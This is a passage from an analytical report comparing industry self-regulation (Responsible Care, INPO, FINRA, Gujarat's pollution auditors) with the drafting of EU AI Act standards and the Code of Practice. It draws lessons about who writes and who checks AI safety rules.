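The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that participation prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched participants with similar non-participants, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The results may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, which gives managers good reason to use the safety advice shared at industry meetings, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

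After Lenox presented follow-up research in 2002, Terry Yosie answered the criticism on the industry's behalf, saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 the programme required third-party certification. King and Lenox had hoped this change would let the association separate clean companies from dirty ones and punish the dirty ones.

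Third-party certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no such effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These results count against the idea that adding an outside checker is enough, though they do not prove that certification had no effect. A certifier can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction plan without learning whether the plan reduces much waste.

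### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended stricter government standards and said the industry should also set and police its own. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, Rees regards it as a surprising success for self-regulation.

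*Hostages of Each Other*, the title of Rees's book, describes the position of nuclear operators after the Three Mile Island accident. Each had reason to fear the worst-run plant in the country, because an accident there could turn the public and the government against all of them. Three Mile Island's containment held, yet the reaction stopped the American industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Operators were also exposed to each other's losses. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO's inspectors to the government's, argues that federal liability law had in effect made them each other's insurers. Because regulation limited competition between utilities, one company had little to gain from another's failure.

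INPO, like Responsible Care, is an industry body. The utilities pay for it according to how many reactors they own, and its board consists mainly of chief executives. But its inspections are far more demanding. When the National Commission examined it in 2010, INPO was sending a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site and another week or two on its report. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting.

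The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 utilities' chief executives and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 led to a shutdown, though no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO announced only the plants with a 1. The closed meeting put pressure on weak managers and let other companies offer them staff and advice.

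Grades also affected the price of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own jointly, could read the grades at INPO's office, and it charged less to insure plants with better grades. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

INPO has no legal authority over its members, so its most serious threat is to bring in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several executives lost their jobs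 in 1988. Peer pressure worked in this case, but only after at least three years and a government shutdown order.

The NRC also makes INPO's secrecy easier to defend by carrying out its own inspections. INPO removes plant names from the lessons it shares and never publishes grades. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. But it identified about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC had not issued a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1982 the NRC had also reduced one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. So even a strong regulator had let an industry body replace some of its work, and the public had lost information as a result.

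Nuclear safety has improved a great deal since 1979. The National Commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold reduction in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. For 2025 the NRC placed no reactor in the three worst of its five performance categories. It is hard to establish how much INPO contributed to this improvement. Every operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were for chemicals, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little scepticism and has asked whether INPO's funding compromises it.

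### FINRA

A brokerage firm cannot leave FINRA and stay in business, because American law requires brokers to belong to a registered securities association and FINRA is the only one (Heritage Foundation, *Reforming FINRA*, 2017). FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It is funded mainly by fees on the firms it oversees, and contract work brought in another $126 million a year, according to the same report.

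FINRA uses its powers often. According to its *What We Do*, in 2023 it brought 610 disciplinary actions, imposed $88.4 million in fines and ordered firms to return $7.5 million to investors. It also referred more than 620 cases of fraud and insider trading to other agencies and the SEC, which supervises it. These figures show that FINRA punishes people, which Responsible Care did not do. They are weak evidence of how much misconduct FINRA misses, and a rise in fines could mean either stricter enforcement or worse behaviour.

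The SEC is the government regulator backing FINRA, much as the NRC backs INPO, but it has closer formal control. FINRA's rules need SEC approval, and a firm can appeal to the SEC against a FINRA penalty. Critics doubt that the SEC watches FINRA closely. An opinion article in The Hill accused the SEC of failing to police conflicts of interest on FINRA's board.

Conflicts of interest are the most persistent complaint about self-regulation in stockbroking. According to FINRA, its board has ten seats for the industry, 11 for the public and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints the other governors, including all the public ones. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a broker, but may have had a long career at one. In August 2026 the public governors included a former finance chief of the investment bank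 Piper Sandler and a former technology chief of Morgan Stanley, alongside three former securities regulators and the general counsel of a Texas pension fund. The chair came from Raymond James, a brokerage.

*FINRA Governance Review*, by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, found that FINRA's board rarely included anyone known mainly as an investor advocate. PIABA raised concerns about five of the 13 public governors at the time, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA board rife with conflicts of interest, new report finds*. A FINRA spokeswoman defended them. People who have worked in the industry may be better at spotting its deceptive practices, so a governor's career is weak evidence of how that governor votes. Closed meetings make the votes hard to check. David Burton of the Heritage Foundation argued in InvestmentNews' *Finra's Board of Governors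 lacks transparency, critics say* (2018) that the board should normally meet in public.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also makes the opposite complaint, that FINRA's rules are partly responsible for the decline in the number of small brokerages. PIABA's members suspect what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, while Heritage's complaint would fit entry-barrier capture. Neither group has shown that large firms deliberately shifted FINRA's rules against the public, so neither has proved capture.

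### Shared liability, sanctions and a regulator

The table sets out the arrangements in the period when researchers studied Responsible Care and INPO most closely, and FINRA's as they stand now.

| Question | Responsible Care, before 2002 | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The trade association | INPO, under a board of utility executives | FINRA, with SEC approval |
| Who pays and chooses the assessor? | Companies assessed themselves | Utilities pay; INPO chooses the team | Brokers pay; FINRA employs the examiners |
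| Who controls access? | Each company | INPO inspects every plant on a fixed cycle | FINRA can demand records from members |
| Who decides what to publish? | The association and its members; emissions data were public by law | INPO, which keeps grades confidential | FINRA |
| Who can impose a penalty? | The association could expel members, but did not | The insurer raises premiums; the NRC can close a plant | FINRA can fine and expel; the SEC can also act |

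Industry governed and paid for both Responsible Care and INPO, so industry leadership alone cannot explain why INPO had so much more influence over its members. The most obvious difference is what happened to members with poor records. A chemical company kept its membership and the respectability that came with it, while a nuclear operator had to answer to its peers and faced a higher insurance bill and possibly the closure of its plant.

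The threat of sanctions can matter even if an organisation seldom imposes them. The National Commission thought that peer pressure had contributed more to Responsible Care's success than formal penalties had. Peer pressure may help to explain the fall in accidents, but it evidently did not make members cut emissions faster. Nuclear executives had more reason to put pressure on one another, because another company's badly run plant threatened their own, and more reason to yield to it, because the NRC could intervene.

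The electricity industry's record outside nuclear power shows how much the regulator matters. Utilities that had resisted regulation of toxic coal ash adopted a voluntary plan to manage it, and the Environmental Protection Agency left them to regulate themselves. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The SEC failed in a similar way when it let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme in 2004. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

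King and Lenox suggest that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company but gain nothing from its success or failure. The NRC fits that description better than a trade association can. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, wrote technical standards for offshore drilling while campaigning against new safety rules. The National Commission found that this lobbying compromised it as a standard-setter, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*.

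Three cases cannot show which condition matters most. INPO had shared liability, sanctions, a strong regulator and only a few dozen members. FINRA has sanctions and a regulator, but its members compete and do not bear each other's losses the way nuclear operators do. It can regulate thousands of firms because Congress made membership compulsory.

### How AI developers compare

Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few enough that their chief executives could meet around one table, and everyone there would understand a bad inspection grade. They also have the money and expertise for serious inspections, as the utilities do.

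Shared liability is weaker among AI developers. A disaster involving one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them, and the public may not distinguish between developers any more carefully than it did between chemical companies. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing products, so a smaller failure at one might send customers to the other two. No joint insurer makes each of them pay for the others' accidents. Legislators could give developers a financial reason to care about their rivals' testing by requiring them all to contribute to a common compensation fund, with higher contributions from those that score badly on safety.

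The Authority's reported design lacks real sanctions. A developer that lost its membership could go on selling its models, whereas a broker that FINRA expels has to close. Copying FINRA's board and funding would not reproduce this sanction, which gives FINRA most of its force and which only a legislature can supply. The founders would have trouble creating their own penalties because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. King and Lenox cite this as one reason the chemical association was so lenient.

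AI also lacks a public regulator that can step in, at least at the federal level. CAISI tests models, but it doesn't license them as the NRC licenses reactors. If the Authority's inspectors found the AI equivalent of Peach Bottom, they could tell the government but couldn't count on anyone to close it. Keeping grades confidential would also be a greater loss to the public than it is in nuclear power, because no federal agency would carry out thousands of inspections of its own.

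Peer inspection is the hardest part of INPO for AI developers to copy. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn how to train a better model, whereas a utility engineer could spend the same time in another utility's control room without learning much that would win customers. Michael Bromwich, who ran the federal offshore drilling regulator, raised the same objection to an INPO for oil companies, which also guard their technology. Developers could use inspectors from outside the industry instead, but they would lose some expertise and most of the pressure that comes from being judged by peers.

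AI technology is also less settled than nuclear power. American reactors stand at fixed sites and use a small number of known designs, and inspectors have had decades to learn which signs of trouble matter. Frontier developers replace their models within months, and the tests for dangerous behaviour are still changing. Even nuclear self-regulation may not survive every change in its industry. Wolak and Taylor argue that changes in the structure of the electricity industry have created conflicts, like those in banking, between public safety and companies' finances.

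The chemical industry's mixed record suggests that a voluntary AI body would work best against dangers that hurt the developers themselves. Every developer wants to stop thieves from copying its models, for example, and would gladly adopt a competitor's method if it worked. Developers have less reason to spend money preventing harm that falls mainly on other people, such as fraud by a model's users, just as chemical companies had less reason to spend money cutting emissions.

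Checking this would require data from outside the Authority. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made members and non-members report their emissions in the same form. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. If AI incidents are reported only to a confidential industry database, researchers will be unable to tell whether the Authority's members are safer than non-members.

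## Who wrote the European Union's AI standards and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes the kind of penalties that the planned Standards Authority lacks. Regulators can fine AI companies and order products off the market. Companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage risk, use representative data and make their systems accurate, but the Act leaves much of the detail open, including how accurate the systems must be. The people who turn these duties into requirements that an engineer can follow therefore have some of the power of a legislator.

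Private standards organisations are writing harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the European Commission (the EU's executive) appointed independent chairs to write a voluntary Code of Practice. AI companies took part in both. Their employees can draft the standards themselves, but the chairs decided the wording of the Code.

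| Question | Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | Code of Practice for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Committee experts draft it, national standards bodies vote, and the Commission accepts or rejects the result | Independent chairs, after consulting developers and others |
| Who pays and chooses the assessor? | For most systems, the company assesses itself | The developer, though the Commission can also appoint experts |
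| Who controls access? | The company, until a regulator intervenes | The developer, until the Commission uses its powers |
| Who decides what to publish? | Mostly the company | Mostly the developer, which reports to the Commission |
| Who can impose a penalty? | Mainly national regulators | The Commission |

### How a standard acquires legal force

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies, to write standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards in five working groups. A company's expert normally joins through a national body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, and pays that body a membership fee.

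The working groups decide by consensus, which in standards work means that no important participant keeps objecting, even if support isn't unanimous. A finished draft goes out for public comment, and the national bodies then vote on it. Each body settles its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. A company can therefore influence a standard twice, through the experts who draft it and through the national committees that decide how to vote.

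The standard has no special legal status until the Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, follows a cited standard, regulators must presume that it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. If it uses another method, it has to show for itself that it complies. Most companies will choose the standard, and most will assess their own compliance, so there may be no outside assessor to notice if the standard is weak.

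The European Commission has more control than this arrangement suggests. It told the EU's ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it cannot rewrite the technical content of one that meets the legal requirements. National governments or the European Parliament can object to a standard after citation.

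### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of who sits on JTC 21, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's names and employers. So Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own list. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added a few who were identified as members in other people's posts or in conference profiles.

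Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people on the committee. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 came from civil society, and 29 fell outside these groups. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, many of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft and IBM each had four.

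The list is incomplete, and LinkedIn may have skewed it. The Commission said the committee had more than 200 experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a figure of over 300, so the researchers found between half and three-quarters of the members. Consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat on JTC 21, though the researchers saw no reason to think that some groups report their membership more than others.

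Some national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees. Industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society had 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. These figures do not depend on LinkedIn, so they make it more likely that the LinkedIn count was roughly right about the balance.

The European Commission has given two different accounts of who took part in writing the standards. In January 2025 it acknowledged that most participants came from industry and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025.

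The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. Industry has a 55% majority if the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list count as industry, but corporations have only 38% if the consultants count as independents. Some consultants work independently and others represent a client, but they do not have to disclose publicly who pays them. The Commission did not define "independents" or give a response rate, and the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login.

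CEN and CENELEC sent the ombudsman their own statement, which gave no membership figures. They defended their openness by pointing to the public comment stage, a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said these efforts went beyond what was customary. They also confirmed their rule that working documents should stay within the participating organisations.

Even an exact count of who attends would be a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a first draft, and everyone else then has to argue for changes. Another participant described people from seven countries making much the same point, which looked like consensus, but they turned out to have the same manager. Both accounts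 are anonymous, but the second is plausible because the rules let a company with offices in seven countries join seven national bodies.

Microsoft employees have also regularly led at least three national delegations. This gives the company a say in how strongly each delegation argues, but it does not give Microsoft three votes, because a head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed on.

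### The dispute over disclosure

Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry that September. The organisation wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make the committee's minutes and working papers public. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on legislation.

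The Commission replied that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying this rule to JTC 21 would bar AI companies and deprive it of their expertise. This is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but publishing experts' employers would not exclude anyone. Against disclosure, the Commission mainly cited the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the finished standards. Those interests might justify withholding drafts and some minutes, but publishing a list of names seems unlikely to reduce sales.

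The law is unsettled on how open the standard-setting process must be. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, and asked whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). On 27 November, she asked the Commission to act on the transparency of the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

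### What a seat costs

The fee to a national body is a small part of the expense. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and the work takes a lot of time. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that taking part in meetings while collecting her members' comments was a full-time job. An expert at another non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents. A large company can spread these costs over many products, and it may recover them if the standard matches what it already does.

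More than a third of the standards that the European committee, JTC 21, was developing in late 2024 closely resembled texts from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Corporate employees had edited six of the seven international texts for which an editor was listed. European civil society groups therefore need to follow the international work as well as JTC 21's, but they have no automatic right to attend the international meetings, and attending would double the resources they need.

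EU law gives four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, the right to take part in standard-setting but not to vote. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year from the EU, of which the workers' group, ETUC, gets €366,000. This has to cover all their work on standards, not only AI. A Commission evaluation found that EU money mostly offsets the costs of taking part, while Corporate Europe Observatory called the funding often insufficient. Both could be true if the money covers the meetings these groups attend but is not enough for them to attend the rest. The environmental group, ECOS, seems only to monitor the AI work.

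The funding has given these groups more than a token presence. ETUC has chaired a task group on inclusiveness since 2023, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Its leadership limits the influence of the largest companies, but small businesses also want rules that are cheap to follow, so they are not a substitute for the people AI systems might harm.

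In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, White and Larsson (2025) argued that academics should participate much more in developing standards. Their own university, Lund, has supported membership of Sweden's AI standards committee. But they expected the opportunity costs, such as lost research time, to be hard to overcome.

### Why the standards are late

By early December 2026 the Commission had cited its first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to run and check its own work. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires such procedures, but is not presumed to have representative data or an accurate product.

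Some of the delay came from the timetable. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, but the EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024. That left nine months to match the standards to the finished law. A slide presentation from the Council of the European Union shows that a new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the rules for high-risk systems were then due to apply.

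A dispute over an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, took up more than another year. One expert described a "big push" by large technology companies to have it adopted as the EU's standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. But ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. If an AI system wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people who never complain, the company that made it may lose very little, so the error could count as minor under a standard concerned with the company's own risks.

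The committee eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission also ruled that the standard was unsuitable for meeting Article 17. This episode is some of the best evidence on whether large companies control the process. They had enough influence to make their preferred text the starting point, but they could not get it adopted unchanged.

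Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately delaying JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level. The companies have since benefited from the delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be ready first (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The EU has since moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into other products to August 2028.

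A company that wanted to avoid the rules for another 16 months therefore had a reason to slow the work on the standards. But having a reason doesn't prove that any company did so, and there are innocent explanations for the delay. JTC 21 needs agreement among hundreds of people on a new subject, and harmonised standards had never before covered fundamental rights. The delay may also have hurt small companies, since they rely more than large ones on standards to work out how to comply.

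To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to allow small groups to finish the most delayed drafts and to let a standard skip the final vote if the response to the public consultation was positive. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained that if a standard skipped the vote, the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. A charity that could not afford two years of meetings and had waited for the consultation might then find that its comments changed nothing in the version that first took legal effect. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the measures could undermine consensus. EN 18286 seems to have gone to a final vote anyway, since CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records one that closed on 11 June 2026.

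### Technical questions and value judgements

The Commission defends industry's place on the committee by citing companies' technical expertise and noting that they will be the main users of the standards. This argument is strongest for questions of measurement, but the AI Act also raises other kinds of question. Article 9 requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable". Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men who apply and 24 of every 100 women with similar qualifications. Women are shortlisted at 80% of the men's rate, so the tool would pass a standard that required a ratio of at least 80%, but fail one that allowed a gap of no more than five percentage points, because the gap is six. An engineer can calculate both figures, but cannot settle on technical grounds which one should decide whether the tool is lawful.

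A committee can avoid the choice by standardising a procedure, such as requiring the company to measure the gap, record it and consider ways to reduce it. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. A company could follow every step and still sell a tool with a large gap. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had the same weakness.

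Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that the Commission should take over the most contested subjects from the standards bodies, using "common specifications". The AI Act permits this, but the Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

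If the Commission wrote common specifications, it would still need technical advice from AI companies, and they would still lobby it, but a public body would have to defend the result. The EU could also divide the work, leaving JTC 21 to decide how to measure a gap between men and women while legislators decide how large a gap to allow. Giorgi accepted that private bodies have some advantages in working out technical details, since a law containing every detail would be even more complex, but she objected to letting those bodies make decisions about fundamental rights.

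### The Code of Practice

The EU used a code of practice for general-purpose models because harmonised standards would have taken too long. Its chairs and vice-chairs were mostly academics, such as Yoshua Bengio, but also included Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. The chairs published a first draft in November 2024, two more over the following months and the final Code in July 2025.

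With so many participants, companies could not outnumber others as easily as in a working group of JTC 21. But they had a more useful advantage in separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, which other participants could not attend. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl had concluded that the largest companies had structural advantages from early in the process.

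Separate meetings can be legitimate, because a developer may be willing to explain how its safeguards fail only if competitors and people who might exploit the failures are not listening. Bengio and another chair, Nuria Oliver, also pointed out that developers are "uniquely placed" to reduce some of the risks. But the meetings let companies argue for weaker requirements with no one there to contradict them. Publishing a summary of each company's requests would have let other participants respond while keeping the sensitive details private.

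### What happened to independent external evaluation

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, which it classes as posing a "systemic risk". The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate these models or appoint independent experts to do so (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*). The Act does not require developers to bring in outside evaluators, so the chairs had to decide whether the Code would.

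In their first draft, they asked developers to let independent experts assess a model's risks and safeguards, but left much of the detail open. By the third draft, in March 2025, this was a separate commitment, with exceptions, to obtain outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release. The final Code keeps the duty to use outside evaluators, but only for model evaluations, which are one part of a risk assessment. If an outside laboratory finds that a model completes 30% of a set of practice cyberattacks, for example, the laboratory can report that figure, but the duty does not extend to reviewing the developer's decision that 30% is safe enough.

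The final Code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two main cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

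Both exceptions help developers and have a reasonable purpose. Outside evaluators are few, and testing every minor update would waste their time. A shortage of evaluators also should not keep a safe model off the market indefinitely. The exceptions' effect depends heavily on who interprets them. A developer could set qualifications so demanding that its search for evaluators fails, or it could compare its new model with a poorly tested predecessor, which would let it call almost any model similarly safe. The AI Office can challenge such claims only if it notices them.

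The requirement became firmer between the first draft and the third, and then its scope narrowed, so the drafts don't show a steady retreat. According to the account that Birhane and colleagues cite, other parts of the Code did worse, and the chairs diluted it at every stage until protections for human rights were optional.

Companies had campaigned for a less demanding Code, so the narrowing went in the direction they wanted. That alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which also requires evidence that the companies' efforts caused the change and that it left the public worse off. The workshops gave companies an opportunity to influence the text. A convincing case for capture would need a developer's request to limit the clause to model evaluations, and some sign that the chairs changed the text because of that request rather than because evaluators were scarce. It would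 also have to explain why companies with such influence failed to remove a duty that the Act does not contain.

### Who signed

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that had signed by August 2025. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. External evaluation is arguably one of those measures, though he was objecting to the Code as a whole. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the external evaluation clause.

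Which companies signed the Code is weak evidence about regulatory capture. If every large developer had signed without objection, critics could have concluded that the Code required too little of them. Meta's refusal suggests that it expected the Code to be a burden, but a company may also refuse to sign in order to bargain for weaker enforcement.

The reliability of an outside evaluation also depends on its method. Paskov and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that small changes in the wording of questions can substantially change a model's score, and that no agreed standards existed for such tests. A developer and its evaluator could therefore follow the Code and still produce a result that nobody else could reproduce. Paskov and colleagues proposed that a group of independent researchers, housed within one of the AI Act's advisory bodies, write evaluation standards and keep them up to date.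 Unlike JTC 21, this group would separate the people who write the tests from the companies that have to pass them.

In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three non-profits, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories wrote that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results.

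## What happens when the assessed firm pays or chooses the assessor

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use outside evaluators but lets developers choose and pay them. Companies in most industries choose and pay their own auditors too. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, and the best evidence on whether they are comes from an experiment with factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

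In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory that researchers later studied hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported the readings to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A factory that sent no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

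Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. At that price, some auditors were presumably inventing readings. None of the parties involved, including the regulator, the factories and the auditors, trusted the results.

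The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of the 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 factories under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
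3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories still audited under the old rules, without warning their auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution.

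Under the old rules, the auditors' readings differed widely from the colleges'. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, and placed 73% just below it (75% to 100% of the limit). The colleges found 59% of factories over the limit and only 19% just below it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

The clustering of readings below the limit came from the auditors, not from the factories' emissions. The colleges' measurements showed that actual emissions varied widely and did not cluster there. Emissions would have clustered there if factories had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if a captured regulator had set the limit at whatever level factories already met.

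The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them than at those that had hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

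Six months after the last audit, factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because of lower water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

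The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the improvement. These factories were the most likely to be penalised. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for pollution less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely.

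### What the experiment can and cannot separate

Because factories were assigned to the new rules at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the package worked. It can't show how much each part contributed, since the same factories received every part and the sample was too small to test each one separately.

Duflo and colleagues offer weaker evidence on two of the parts, pay for accuracy and re-checks. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began, although something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at a factory under the old rules then reported more accurately at other factories under those rules, which suggests that re-checks have some effect by themselves.

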